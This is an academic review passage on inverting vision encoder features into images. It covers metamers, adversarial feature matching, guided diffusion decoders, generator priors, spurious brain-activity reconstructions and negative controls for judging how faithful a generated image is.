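A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, while a ResNet-50 feature has only 2,048 numbers. The image can therefore change very slightly in at least 148,480 independent directions without changing the feature. Many of these small changes can add up to a completely different picture.

An invisible change can also cancel the effect of a visible one. Suppose one number in the feature is a weighted sum of the pixel values, which lie between 0 and 1. The weights all have the same size but random signs, and their squares add up to 1. Pasting an object into the picture changes a tenth of the pixel values by 0.5 each. These changes are unrelated to the signs of the weights, so they mostly cancel out, and the sum typically moves by only 0.16. Shifting about 15,600 pixel values, again roughly a tenth of them, by a single grey level (1/255)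 in the direction that moves the sum back would cancel the object's effect. These shifts are too small to see, so the object remains clearly visible. A real encoder is more complicated, but it behaves approximately like a weighted sum for small changes.

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, used this effect deliberately. They gave a photograph nearly the same internal features as a different photograph, through changes too small to notice. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) writes their search as

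$$\min_I \|\phi_k(I) - \phi_k(I_g)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|I - I_s\|_\infty < \delta$$

where $\phi_k$ is the output of layer $k$, $I_s$ is the photograph to alter, $I_g$ is the one to imitate, and $\delta$ limits the change to any single pixel value. Sabour and colleagues also inverted the altered features. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the resulting images resembled the imitated photograph. The inversion had correctly shown what the feature contained, but the result looked nothing like the photograph that the feature came from.

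Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, approached the problem from the other side and changed what an image shows while keeping the network's output fixed. They built a classifier $F$ that is fully invertible, so every image corresponds to exactly one output vector and the reverse. The first 1,000 numbers of the vector, $z_s$, are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest, $z_n$. They then combined the class scores of one image with the remaining numbers $\tilde{z}_n$ of another:

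$$x = F^{-1}(z_s, \tilde{z}_n)$$

The resulting image looked like the second image but had exactly the class scores of the first. The classifier's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to the 28.7% of the standard network VGG19. A gradient search produced the same kind of image for an ordinary ResNet-152, but the scores matched only approximately. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this to the usual training loss, which rewards a classifier for finding enough evidence to name the class but not for using all the evidence available.

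Excessive invariance, in which a classifier fails to react to a meaningful change, differs from the better-known excessive sensitivity, in which a tiny change flips the classifier's answer. The same image can be an example of both. Suppose an image looks like a cat but has the class scores of a truck photograph. The classifier has reacted too strongly to the meaningless difference between this image and a cat photograph, and has failed to react to the meaningful difference between it and the truck photograph. Feature inversion starts from the truck photograph, so its adversarial matches appear as excessive invariance.

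### Metamers that people cannot recognise

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested how often metamers are recognisable to people. They started from random noise, so as not to favour any kind of object, and adjusted the pixels by gradient descent. The search minimized

$$\frac{\|A - A'\|}{\|A\|}$$

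where $A$ is the full output of one layer for a photograph and $A'$ is the same layer's output for the metamer. Each search ran for 24,000 steps. The largest allowed step started at 1 and halved every 3,000 steps.

A metamer had to meet two criteria before the researchers showed it to anyone. First, its match with the photograph had to be far better than chance. The researchers defined chance by comparing a million random pairs of training images on two kinds of correlation and on the signal-to-noise ratio, and the metamer's score had to fall outside the resulting distribution on all three. This is a demanding test, since a million random ImageNet pairs include about a thousand of the same class. Second, the network had to assign the metamer and the photograph to the same one of 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bottle or truck. For networks without a classifier, the researchers trained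 one on top.

In the vision experiments, participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then chose one of the 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6% of the time. Metamers of early layers looked much like the source photograph, and people recognised them. Recognition declined from layer to layer and was close to chance for the last layers of all ten standard networks in the main experiments. Many of these late metamers looked like noise, but the networks classified them as well as they classified the photographs. Poor optimisation does not explain the result, because the correlations were generally close to 1 and the small differences in match quality did not predict which metamers people could recognise.

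Self-supervised networks gave similar results, even though they are explicitly trained to be invariant to changes such as cropping. Training on images with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not help either.

Adversarial training finds small image changes that would mislead a network and trains it to give the right answer anyway. It made the networks' metamers much more recognisable, though still less so than photographs. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this benefit. But more robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two equally robust variants of AlexNet also differed widely in how recognisable their metamers were. Reducing a network's excessive sensitivity therefore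 does not automatically remove its excessive invariance.

Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on the other networks. Other networks were generally as unable as people to recognise metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 layers of the vision networks, how well people recognised the metamers correlated strongly with how well other networks did. Much of the information each network discards is therefore specific to that network, and recognising objects doesn't require discarding it.

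### How the search changes the picture

These results cover only the images that one kind of search finds, and other images may match the same features. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not sample metamers evenly. When they added a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, AlexNet's metamers became easier to recognise, but the features tended to match less well. At AlexNet's first stage, only 2 of 400 images met the matching criteria under the strongest penalty.

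*Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) argues that such choices in the loss are the main reason earlier studies disagreed about whether late layers have human-like invariances. It recommends comparing networks without any such penalty. Feather and colleagues likewise left the penalty out of their main experiments, because anything that makes the images look natural can hide how far a network's invariances differ from ours. This is a problem for generative decoders, because a pretrained generator pushes images towards looking natural far more strongly than a smoothness penalty does. Recognisable images from such a decoder therefore don't show that the encoder's metamers are generally recognisable. But researchers who want to know what a feature reveals about photographs have good reason to exclude images that look like static.

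Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, found recognisable metamers for late layers without using a generator. Their search matches several networks by taking ten steps on one network's loss, then ten on the next, for 40,000 steps in all. Late metamers for single networks were unrecognisable, as before, but those for a group of four convolutional networks (AlexNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt) were recognisable even at 80% of the networks' depth. Other networks classified these late metamers correctly 42% of the time on average, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments.

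An image that matches all four networks also matches ResNet-50. So if the group's matches are about as close as those for single networks, ResNet-50 does have recognisable late metamers, but a search that uses only ResNet-50 tends to miss them. The method failed for a group of standard vision transformers, whose metamers were neither natural-looking nor recognisable. Metamers for adversarially trained transformers looked natural, but other networks often failed to classify them, so a natural appearance does not guarantee that the content has survived. Lukas and colleagues measured recognition with networks and image-quality scores, not with human participants.

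Matching several encoders at once also makes it harder to learn about any one of them. Suppose a second encoder outputs column sums alongside the row-sum encoder from the four-pixel example. Only the source image matches both features, so a search using both encoders would recover it. A viewer might then conclude that the row encoder encodes whether the pixel is on the left or right, when that information came entirely from the column encoder.

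Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, searched for invariances without using gradients. They used an image generator by Dosovitskiy and Brox, which turns 4,096 numbers into a picture, and an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly varies those numbers and keeps the best results. The search aims to preserve the activation of one output unit of ResNet-50, such as the one for "cup", while moving the image as far as possible from a reference image. It can measure this distance in pixels or in the output of a middle or late layer.

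Increasing the distance in pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast, while increasing it in the middle layer changed texture, and in the late layer, pose or the number of objects. In a test with 25 people and 12 categories, images for the standard ResNet-50 were more recognisable when the search maximized distance in the late layer. Images for an adversarially trained version became less recognisable when the search used deeper layers, but they were still more recognisable than the standard network's images.

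This result is compatible with those for metamers because depth means something different in the two experiments. Feather and colleagues kept a whole layer's output nearly fixed, whereas Tausani and colleagues kept only one unit's activation roughly constant and made the chosen layer's output as different as possible. The match was also loose, with the unit's activation falling by 34% on average in a test on the adversarially trained network that measured distance in pixels. Still, the experiment shows that a late layer can be associated with either the least or the most recognisable images, depending on the search. It also shows that using a generator doesn't guarantee recognisable images, since people found many of the standard network's images hard to recognise even though they lacked the fine noise typical of searches over pixels.

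### When guidance lowers the loss without improving the image

The guided decoder is vulnerable to adversarial matches because it follows the encoder's gradient thousands of times. Shen and colleagues call a gradient adversarial if it lowers the loss without moving the image in the intended direction. Their failed run towards the class "indigo bird" reached a low loss this way.

One experiment made a classifier's gradients visible by taking 1,000 gradient steps from a random background, without any diffusion model. The accumulated changes resembled the target classes, "cock" and "goldfinch", when the classifier had been trained on noisy images, like those used in older guidance methods, but not when it was an ordinary ResNet-50.

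Shen and colleagues explain the difference by smoothing. Suppose the loss $\ell$ is always between 0 and $C$ but can jump abruptly between neighbouring images. Averaging it over random noise of size $\sigma$ gives

$$\hat\ell(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(x + \sigma\epsilon)]$$

For any direction $u$ of length 1, the slope of the averaged loss is

$$u \cdot \nabla\hat\ell(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(x+\sigma\epsilon)\,(u\cdot\epsilon)]$$

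Since $\ell$ is at most $C$ and the average size of $u \cdot \epsilon$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, the slope cannot exceed

$$\frac{C}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, for example, the slope of the averaged loss is at most $1.6\,C$, however jagged the original loss was, so a tiny change to the image can't cause a large drop in the averaged loss. A classifier trained on noisy images behaves roughly like this average, while an encoder trained only on clean images has no such limit.

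The protection weakens as the noise falls. At the last of the 1,000 diffusion steps, $\sigma$ is 0.01 and the limit rises to about $80\,C$. Even a classifier trained on noisy images may therefore give misleading gradients while the generator is adding the finest details.

Training-free guidance could imitate this smoothing by adding noise to the estimated image $\hat{x}_0$ and averaging the gradients, but images have so many dimensions that this would take an impractical number of noisy copies. Shen and colleagues instead average over a small set $\mathcal{T}$ of random alterations, such as shifts, changes of size or colour, and blanked-out patches:

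$$g = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{T \in \mathcal{T}} \nabla_{x_t}\, \ell\big(f(T(\hat{x}_0))\big)$$

A noise pattern that misleads the encoder usually has to be in exactly the right place, so it contributes little when gradients are averaged over altered versions of the image, whereas a bird is still recognisable after a small shift. With ten alterations, ResNet-50's accumulated gradients began to show the target's colour and shape.

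Using altered copies of the image during the search has a side effect when the aim is to match a particular feature. If the encoder registers position, shifted copies of the source photograph no longer have the target feature, so even the source has a loss above zero. The search then favours images whose altered copies match on average. Researchers can still use alterations during the search if they measure the final residual on the unaltered image. Shirahama and colleagues' guided decoder does not use alterations. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial gradients cannot be fully eliminated without training.

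### How people rated the guided decoder's images

Shirahama and colleagues asked three computer science students to compare each generated image with its source photograph on a four-point scale. A score of 4 means the objects, background and layout are acceptably similar. A 3 means the image is slightly unrealistic or one of these elements differs. A 2 means the image is unrealistic but the main objects are recognisable, and a 1 means no main object is recognisable.

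For CLIP, the mean score was about 2.5. The students found no main object recognisable in 6.3% of ratings for MS-COCO sources and 13.6% for ImageNet sources. Most images therefore pass a basic version of the second premise, since a person can recognise what they show. They were much more recognisable than the late metamers of Feather and colleagues, although the tests are not equivalent. The students could see the source photograph while rating, whereas participants in the metamer study saw only the metamer, and only briefly.

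With ResNet-50 as the encoder, the students also rated images from RCDM:

| Sources | Decoder | Score 4 | Score 3 | Score 2 | Score 1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO | Guided | 8.6% | 24.0% | 48.3% | 19.0% | 2.223 |
| MS-COCO | RCDM | 0.3% | 16.0% | 53.0% | 30.6% | 1.860 |
| ImageNet | Guided | 15.6% | 24.3% | 44.6% | 15.3% | 2.403 |
| ImageNet | RCDM | 8.3% | 36.0% | 43.0% | 12.6% | 2.400 |

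On ImageNet, the two decoders have nearly the same mean rating. Each mean comes from 300 ratings, so changing a single rating by one point would close the gap. The guided decoder matches the target features much more closely, with a squared distance over both collections about 32 times smaller than RCDM's, but this did not improve its average rating there. Its ratings were more spread out than RCDM's, with more of the highest scores and slightly more of the lowest.

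Shirahama and colleagues suggest that the tie may reflect RCDM's training on ImageNet, which gives it an advantage with such photographs. This is plausible because the scale combines realism with similarity to the source. RCDM could gain points for realism and lose them for similarity, while the guided decoder does the reverse. Asking about realism and similarity separately would show whether this happened.

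They also suggest that image quality may depend on encoder quality, because the students gave the lowest score more often for ResNet-50 than for CLIP. But nearly all of that difference comes from MS-COCO, where ResNet-50 received the lowest score in 19.0% of ratings and CLIP in 6.3%. On ImageNet, the figures were 15.3% and 13.6%, a difference of about five ratings. ResNet-50 learned only ImageNet's categories, so its features may be less suited to everyday scenes without being worse in general.

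### Insensitivity or exploitation

Two of the CLIP images show why a flawed match is hard to interpret. One is a wolf whose body parts don't fit together, and the other is meant to be a grey fox but is unrecognisable. The features of both images are very close to their targets. Shirahama and colleagues suggest that CLIP may give little weight to anatomy and may have a poorly developed concept of a grey fox.

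For the wolf, this explanation assumes insensitivity, meaning that the broken anatomy makes little difference to the feature. The alternative is exploitation, in which the broken anatomy does change the feature but the search has found other changes that cancel the effect, like the invisible correction in the weighted-sum example. Repairing the wolf's body while leaving the rest of the image alone would help tell the two apart. The feature would barely move if CLIP is insensitive to anatomy, but it would move away from the target if the search exploited CLIP, because the other changes would have nothing left to cancel.

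The feature's insensitivity to anatomy also cannot explain by itself why the anatomy is wrong. If the feature contained no information about anatomy, matching it would not require damaging the anatomy, and the wolf should look as good as the ones Stable Diffusion draws without guidance. Something else must have caused the damage, possibly that Stable Diffusion draws wolves badly or that the large corrections disrupted its denoising.

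There is some evidence for exploitation. In the trial of guidance weights, doubling the chosen weight brought the features closer to the target but made some images too unrealistic to interpret. Some of the closer match may therefore have come from changes that mean nothing to a viewer. The trial also counts against Shirahama and colleagues' hypothesis that unrealistic content wastes space in the image, and that a more realistic image would therefore match the feature better. Shen and colleagues found that universal guidance, the basis for the guided decoder, sometimes produced misshapen objects, and they consider adversarial gradients the likely cause. But a larger weight also disrupts denoising directly, so neither observation establishes whether exploitation explains the wolf image.

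The grey fox is even weaker evidence about CLIP. About a tenth of the ratings for the CLIP images were "unrecognisable", so images of some animals would fail even if CLIP handled every species equally well. To show a problem with grey foxes in particular, researchers would have to generate images from many grey fox photographs and find that these images fail more often than those of other animals.

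### Three checks on a suspicious match

Three checks can help to tell insensitivity from exploitation:

| Check | Expected result with insensitivity | Expected result with exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Alter the generated image slightly | The feature moves about as far as the source's does under the same alteration | The feature moves much further |
| Use a held-out encoder | The match carries over if that encoder has the same insensitivity | The match is usually lost |
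| Use a second generator | The flaw disappears if that generator draws the object well | Flaws tend to recur at the same residual |

The easiest check is to shift, resize or slightly blur the generated image and encode it again. The researcher does the same with the source photograph for comparison, because an encoder may legitimately respond to a shift or a blur. The check can detect only patterns that the alteration destroys. For example, the guided decoder already rounds its pixels during the search, so its matches have to survive rounding, and surviving it is no evidence against coarser patterns.

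A held-out encoder checks the generated image but plays no part in generating it. Shen and colleagues used one to avoid rewarding adversarial images. They guided generation with one version of CLIP, ViT-B/16, and scored the fit between image and prompt with a larger one, ViT-L/14. Their improved method scored 27.7, compared with 25.7 for universal guidance and 25.9 for the best of the other methods. The gain therefore carries over to an encoder that the search could not exploit directly. The method combined random alterations with an adaptive step size, so the gain may not come from the alterations alone.

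Neukirch and colleagues published the most complete check of this kind for a feature decoder. They generated images from the features of each of their three classifiers and tested them with all three. The table shows how often the predictions for the source and the reconstruction agreed by the top-five measure, with the figure for the top class alone in brackets:

| Tested with | Images from ResNet-50 features | Images from ConvNeXt features | Images from SwinV2 features |
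|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87% (63%) | 92% (72%) | 94% (77%) |
| ConvNeXt | 85% (60%) | 94% (76%) | 95% (79%) |
| SwinV2 | 87% (65%) | 95% (80%) | 95% (81%) |

Agreement depends mostly on which features the decoder received. ResNet-50 agrees more often on images made from SwinV2's features (77%) than on those made from its own (63%). If the images exploited weaknesses of one classifier, agreement would instead be highest when a classifier judged images made from its own features, and would drop sharply elsewhere.

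This is good evidence against adversarial matches in FeatInv, though they were not very likely anyway, because FeatInv does not follow the classifier's gradient and so has no direct way to exploit the classifier. Class agreement is also a coarse measure. The three classifiers ranked the named class first for 68% to 72% of the baseline images, which were made from class names alone. That is more often than they agreed on the images made from ResNet-50's features. The table shows that the object's class carries over between encoders, but not that colours, poses or other details do.

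This check matters more for the guided decoder, but Shirahama and colleagues mention a held-out encoder only as future work. They would use it to track the image's feature from step to step and detect unrealistic content. A simpler test would encode the finished image and the source photograph with the held-out encoder, then check whether their features are closer together than the source's feature is to that of the nearest other photograph.

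A success in this test would be more informative than a failure, because an image can fail without having exploited the first encoder. In the four-pixel example, the image with its white pixel at the top right has the same row sums as the source but different column sums, so it would fail with a held-out encoder that outputs column sums. It matches under the row encoder because row sums do not distinguish left from right. The metamer experiments suggest that such differences between encoders are common. After a failure, the other two checks are therefore needed to determine whether the image exploited the first encoder or differs from the source in a way that only the second encoder detects.

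Even if a second encoder also matches the image to the target, the result is not conclusive, because many adversarial images also mislead networks they were not made for. The risk is probably greater when the two encoders have similar architectures and training, so two versions of CLIP are a weaker check than CLIP and a self-supervised encoder such as DINOv2.

The third check, a second generator, can show whether a flaw comes from the first one. Comparing RCDM with the guided decoder cannot show this, because their images match the target feature to very different degrees. RCDM could produce a wolf with sound anatomy only because it did not have to match the feature as closely. Shirahama and colleagues plan to try other pretrained diffusion models, including PixelDiT, which generates pixels directly. If PixelDiT produced sound wolves with residuals as small as Stable Diffusion's, matching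 the feature would not require broken anatomy. This would not settle whether CLIP's features reflect anatomy, since a sound wolf and a broken one could have nearly the same feature either because CLIP is insensitive to the difference or because the search had compensated for it in the broken one.

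## What the generator adds from its own training

The target feature rarely determines everything in an image, and the generator fills in the rest with whatever was common in its training data. An image can therefore match the feature closely and look like an ordinary photograph, yet still mislead people who interpret it. The argument's third premise is that what the image shows comes from the feature and not from the generator.

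### The prior restricted to the preimage set

Even an exact sampler fills in what the feature leaves open, because it draws each matching image in proportion to its probability under the generator prior $p(x)$. For a tolerance of $\delta$, its output distribution is

$$q(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(x)}{p(P_\delta(\varphi_0))} & \text{if } x \in P_\delta(\varphi_0) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

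where $p(P_\delta(\varphi_0))$ is the total probability of the preimage set. The target feature determines only which images are allowed. Among those, the prior determines how often each one appears.

The share of outputs with some attribute $a$ is therefore $p(a \mid P_\delta(\varphi_0))$, the attribute's share among the generator's matching images. If the feature stores only that the picture contains a cow, grass appears as often as it does in the generator's cow pictures. A second generator, trained on photographs of cows in barns, would show barns for the same feature, and its images would match just as well. A more realistic generator would still add details that the feature doesn't store, and would make them look more convincing.

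### Why a constant attribute may not be encoded

*Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) uses RCDM to visualize the averaged features of a new kind of encoder. It also uses the rule of Bordes and colleagues that whatever all samples share is encoded.

Suppose again that the feature stores only "cow", and that 95% of the generator's cows stand on grass. Five independent samples will all show grass with probability $0.95^5 = 0.77$. In about three trials out of four, someone who followed the rule would wrongly conclude that the encoder registers the grass. But if only 1% of the generator's cows stand on snow, five snowy samples in a row would almost never happen by chance:

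| Share of the generator's cows with the attribute | Chance that five samples all show it | Samples needed to push that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.77 | 59 |
| 50% | 0.03 | 5 |
| 10% | 0.00001 | 2 |
| 1% | 0.0000000001 | 1 |

With the guided decoder, 59 samples would take about six days on one consumer graphics card. Choosing source photographs with unusual attributes takes much less computing time. One snowy sample from a photograph of a cow on snow is better evidence than 50 grassy samples from a photograph of a cow in a meadow. If the encoder did not encode the background, the snowy result would have a 1% chance of occurring and the grassy result an 8% chance. The green stop sign that Rathjens and colleagues used was informative for the same reason.

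The very small probabilities in the table are correct only if the samples are independent draws from the ideal distribution and the feature stores nothing else that bears on the attribute. A guided decoder's outputs are not fair samples from that distribution. The second condition fails if, for example, the feature records that the lower half of the picture is nearly white, because the generator will then draw snow far more often than 1% of the time. In that case, five snowy samples show that something in the feature makes snow likely, but it could be the brightness alone.

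Shirahama and colleagues report that their guided decoder tends to keep details that RCDM loses, such as the hairs and red parts of a tarantula's legs, the light on a computer monitor, and a dish and bottles on a table. Almost any generator would draw a tarantula with hairy legs, and most monitors in photographs are probably switched on, so the hairs and the light could come from the generator's training. The red parts are stronger evidence that the encoder represents them if Stable Diffusion usually draws plain brown tarantulas, but the researchers don't report how often it does. The comparison with RCDM can't show whether the details came from the encoder or the generator, because RCDM has a different prior as well as a larger residual.

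### Spurious reconstruction from brain activity

The most thorough studies of this problem come from neuroscience, where researchers try to reconstruct what a person is looking at from functional MRI (fMRI). The scanner measures activity in thousands of small volumes of the brain, called voxels. A typical system uses regression to predict an image network's features from the voxel values, then passes these features to a pretrained generator.

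In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) tested two systems that reconstruct images from brain activity by using CLIP's text features to guide a diffusion model. On the Natural Scenes Dataset, recorded while people viewed MS-COCO photographs, the better of the two captured most of the layout and content of the pictures. On Deeprecon, a dataset whose test images come from categories absent from the training data, the output of both systems still looked realistic but resembled the originals much less. Even when the participant had seen a simple geometric shape, the systems generated a realistic picture of something else. An older method, iCNN, gave faithful results on both datasets. It also uses a pretrained generator, but searches for an image whose features match those translated from brain activity, so using a generator doesn't inevitably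 obscure the information in that activity.

Part of the explanation is how similar the images in the Natural Scenes Dataset are. Their CLIP text features form about 40 clusters, each of which a single word such as "giraffe" or "tennis" can describe, and the training and test images share these clusters. A linear regression can only output weighted sums of the $N$ feature vectors $y_i$ in its training data:

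$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, y_i$$

The brain activity determines the weights $m_i$. When the training features are tightly clustered, the predictions stay near those clusters. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. To test for it, they removed one cluster at a time from the training data. The predicted features often did not identify the missing cluster for any of its test images. The system had mostly been sorting brain activity into categories from its training data, and the diffusion model had generated a plausible picture for each.

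In another test, the researchers independently shuffled each voxel's values across the test images, which should destroy all information about what the participant saw. They then generated five images per test picture and kept the one most similar to the true picture, as the original study of one system had done. They still obtained convincing likenesses.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. If the 40 clusters are equally common and the system picks one at random each time, the chance that at least one of five attempts falls in the right cluster is

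$$1 - \left(\tfrac{39}{40}\right)^5 = 0.12$$

About 12 of 100 test pictures would get an image of the right kind of thing, more than enough to fill a figure in a paper.

A popular score can hide the problem too. Pairwise identification asks whether a reconstruction is closer to its own original than to another randomly chosen test image, so guessing gives 50%. Suppose a system recovers the category and nothing more, there are $k$ equally common categories, and it tells images from different categories apart with probability $q$. Its expected accuracy is

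$$\frac{1}{k}\cdot 0.5 + \left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right) q$$

With $q = 1$, this is 75% for two categories and 95% for ten, even though the system can't distinguish any two images within a category.

Shirakawa and colleagues also skipped the brain data and gave the generators the true features of the test images. This recovery check shows the best result a system could achieve if it translated brain data into features perfectly. The text-guided systems produced images with content similar to the originals, but the images did not look like them. iCNN's images closely resembled the originals.

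### How little signal a good picture needs

Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *BrainBits*, measured how much of the brain signal such systems use. They passed the voxel values through a bottleneck, a learned linear map that reduces about 14,000 numbers to a chosen smaller number, and trained the rest of the system on the output. Brain-Diffuser, one of the two systems that Shirakawa and colleagues examined, reached 75% to 100% of its original score with 50 numbers, depending on the measure. These 50 were partly redundant, since about 16 independent directions accounted for 95% of their variance.

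To interpret the scores, they added two reference points. The floor comes from training and running the system on random numbers in place of brain data, and the ceiling comes from giving the generator the true features:

| Similarity measure | Floor (random input) | Ceiling (true features) |
|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| CLIP | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Structural similarity | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Pixel correlation | 0.05 | 0.70 |

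On the CLIP measure, images made from pure noise reach 55% of the ceiling. If the percentages for the bottleneck are ratios of raw scores, high floors like this one inflate them. It would be fairer to subtract the noise score first, which would put a CLIP score of 0.68 halfway between noise and the ceiling. The general finding holds either way, because the curves level off early on every measure. Mayo and colleagues conclude that the generator supplies many of the details.

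*MEIcoder* (Sobotka, Baroni and Antolík, 2025) offers a comparison closer to the guided decoder, using the responses of individual neurons. It tested two existing methods that invert a network trained to predict those responses from images. One searches over pixels, and the other uses the network to guide a frozen diffusion model. The diffusion method gives sharper images, but Sobotka and colleagues found that they often contained features absent from the originals. Their pixel correlation with the originals was also lower, both on the two mouse datasets (0.495 against 0.611, and 0.365 against 0.453) and on simulated cat neurons (0.667 against 0.833). The two methods may differ in more than the generator, so the generator may not account for the whole gap. The invented content was easy to spot in a third system, also built on pretrained generators, where one reconstruction contained a woman's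 face and another a giraffe that were not in the original images.

### What carries over to vision encoders

An encoder study avoids several of these difficulties. Brain recordings are noisy and scarce, whereas a researcher can compute an encoder's feature exactly for any number of photographs. No regression stands between the signal and the generator, so the guided decoder can't suffer from output dimension collapse in this form. (Trained decoders can still fail on unfamiliar kinds of input, as RCDM did with segmentation masks.)

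Most importantly, the researcher can run the encoder on the generated image. If the generator produced a giraffe from the feature of a bus, the residual would be large and the researcher could discard the image. Neuroscientists would have to show the generated image to the same person and scan them again, and the new recording would be noisy too. Reconstructions of the wrong category are therefore much easier to catch in encoder studies. However, the residual does not test attributes that the feature does not determine. If the encoder ignores the ground, a cow on grass and a cow on snow would both pass.

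Encoder studies always start from true features, so each one is a kind of recovery check. If a brain-decoding system gets the true CLIP feature and returns a different-looking picture, it has a defect, because its purpose is to recover what the person saw. In an encoder study, though, the same outcome may be a finding about CLIP, provided the new picture has the target feature.

A successful recovery can also be ambiguous. Shirakawa and colleagues inverted the layers of VGG19, a 19-layer image classifier, using three kinds of search. Searching over pixels recovered the source image reasonably well up to about layer 11. A weak prior, which favours the general structure of images but was not trained on photographs, extended this to layer 13, and a pretrained generator extended it to layer 15. The researchers infer that much of the image information survives into the later layers. The generator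 may have helped the search find information the layer still held, or it may have supplied typical content where the layer had lost the original. Unusual details in the source could distinguish these explanations, since a generator would be unlikely to supply the right ones by chance.

### How much a convincing image is worth

In a later paper, two of the researchers behind the spurious-reconstruction study turned its lesson into a general account of evidence. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, distinguish two statements about a generated result. $T$ means that it really carries the information it is supposed to carry, and $C$ means that it looks convincing. Observers see $C$ and want to know about $T$. By Bayes' rule, seeing $C$ multiplies the odds of $T$ by the likelihood ratio

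$$\Lambda = \frac{\Pr(C \mid T)}{\Pr(C \mid \text{not } T)}$$

Genuine results usually look convincing, so the value of the evidence depends mainly on how often spurious results look convincing too. Kamitani and Shirakawa illustrate this with assumed figures for a brain reconstruction. If genuine reconstructions look realistic 95% of the time and spurious ones 90% of the time, a genuine reconstruction is only 1.06 times as likely to look realistic as a spurious one. If the test is instead to pick out the true picture from 100 candidates, and genuine reconstructions succeed 90% of the time and spurious ones 1% of the time, a genuine reconstruction is 90 times as likely to pass. The choice of test can therefore change how much evidence the same image provides.

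In their account, people are impressed by generated images because they picture an enormous range of alternatives. An observer may feel that the system has hit one picture out of $N$ possible ones, when chance alone would produce a convincing one with probability $1/k$, where $k$ is much smaller than $N$. The overestimate, $\log(N/k)$, is what they call phantom evidence. Higher resolution increases $N$ but not $k$, so it makes the image more impressive without making it better evidence. Selection increases the overestimate further. If researchers try $m$ times and keep the best result, the denominator rises to

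$$1 - \left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^m$$

With $k = 40$ and $m = 5$, this is the 12% calculated for the shuffled brain data. In their running example, $k$ is 50 and the numerator is 0.9, so the ratio falls from 45 for a single attempt to 2.7 for the best of 20.

In the cow example, let $T$ be the statement that the feature stores the grass, and $C$ the observation that all five samples show it. The ratio is $1/0.77$, or 1.3, so the observation should barely change anyone's mind. The same pictures are much better evidence that the feature stores "cow". If one in a thousand of the generator's images shows a cow, a single cow picture gives a ratio of about 1,000 for that claim. Kamitani and Shirakawa make the general point that a denominator is meaningful only if researchers state which alternative it refers to.

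This is why some of Shirahama and colleagues' conclusions are safer than others. They infer from their ratings that a photograph's main objects can usually be recovered from its CLIP feature alone. The evidence for this is good, because an unguided generator would seldom draw a bedroom by chance when the source photograph shows one, but it is weaker for bedside lamps and other details that usually accompany a bedroom.

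On this account, whether selecting among generated images is harmful depends on whether the selection uses the source photograph. An image computed from a feature can't contain more information about the source than the feature does, unless some comes from elsewhere. Choosing the best of five images by comparing them with the source adds such information. So does starting the search from a blurred copy of the source, or adding a text prompt that describes its background, as two of the training-free decoders did. The guided decoder chooses the best image in a run using only the distance to the target feature, so its choice adds none. But if researchers then display the examples that look most like their sources, they add information from the sources.

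Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge that the mathematics is ordinary Bayesian inference, and that nobody can calculate the overestimate as an absolute number because it depends on what the observer imagined. They recommend measuring the denominator by running the whole procedure with the information removed.

### Negative controls for an encoder study

A negative control of this kind shows how often convincing images appear anyway. There are several ways to build one for an encoder:

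| Target in the control run | What the control removes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A shuffled feature, with each number taken from a different image | The combination of values that belongs to the source | No image may have this feature |
| The feature of an image from another class | Everything specific to the source, including its class | A decoder that extracts only the class passes |
| The feature of another image from the same class | Everything specific to the source except its class | The two photographs differ in many ways |
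| The source's feature from an encoder with random weights | What the encoder learned in training | The feature still depends on the source |

Shuffling the features is the closest equivalent to the voxel test, but it suits trained decoders better than guided ones. A trained decoder returns a picture for any input, while a guided decoder may end up far from a shuffled target, as it did with captions. The control images would then differ from those made from unshuffled features both in the information used to make them and in how closely they match their targets. Researchers should report the residual for both sets of images.

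Bordes and colleagues show RCDM samples for a photograph of the Earth from a randomly initialised ResNet-50 next to samples from trained versions. Random weights still turn different photographs into different features, so details of the source can get through. If the snow under a cow also appears with a random encoder, that shows only that the feature can carry snow without training, not that the generator invented it. The random-encoder control takes much less work with a guided decoder than with RCDM, which would need retraining.

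Researchers can also remove only part of a feature. Bordes and colleagues took the SimCLR feature of a photograph of a dog in clothes and found which numbers were most often non-zero in the features of its nearest neighbours. RCDM produced various clothes without a dog when they set those numbers to zero, and a different dog wearing clothes when they substituted the values from that dog's photograph without clothes. The dog in the usual samples therefore depended on this part of the feature and was not a common subject the decoder would have drawn anyway. However, a feature with many zeros may fall outside the range the decoder was trained on, so the absence of a dog is more informative than the exact look of the clothes.

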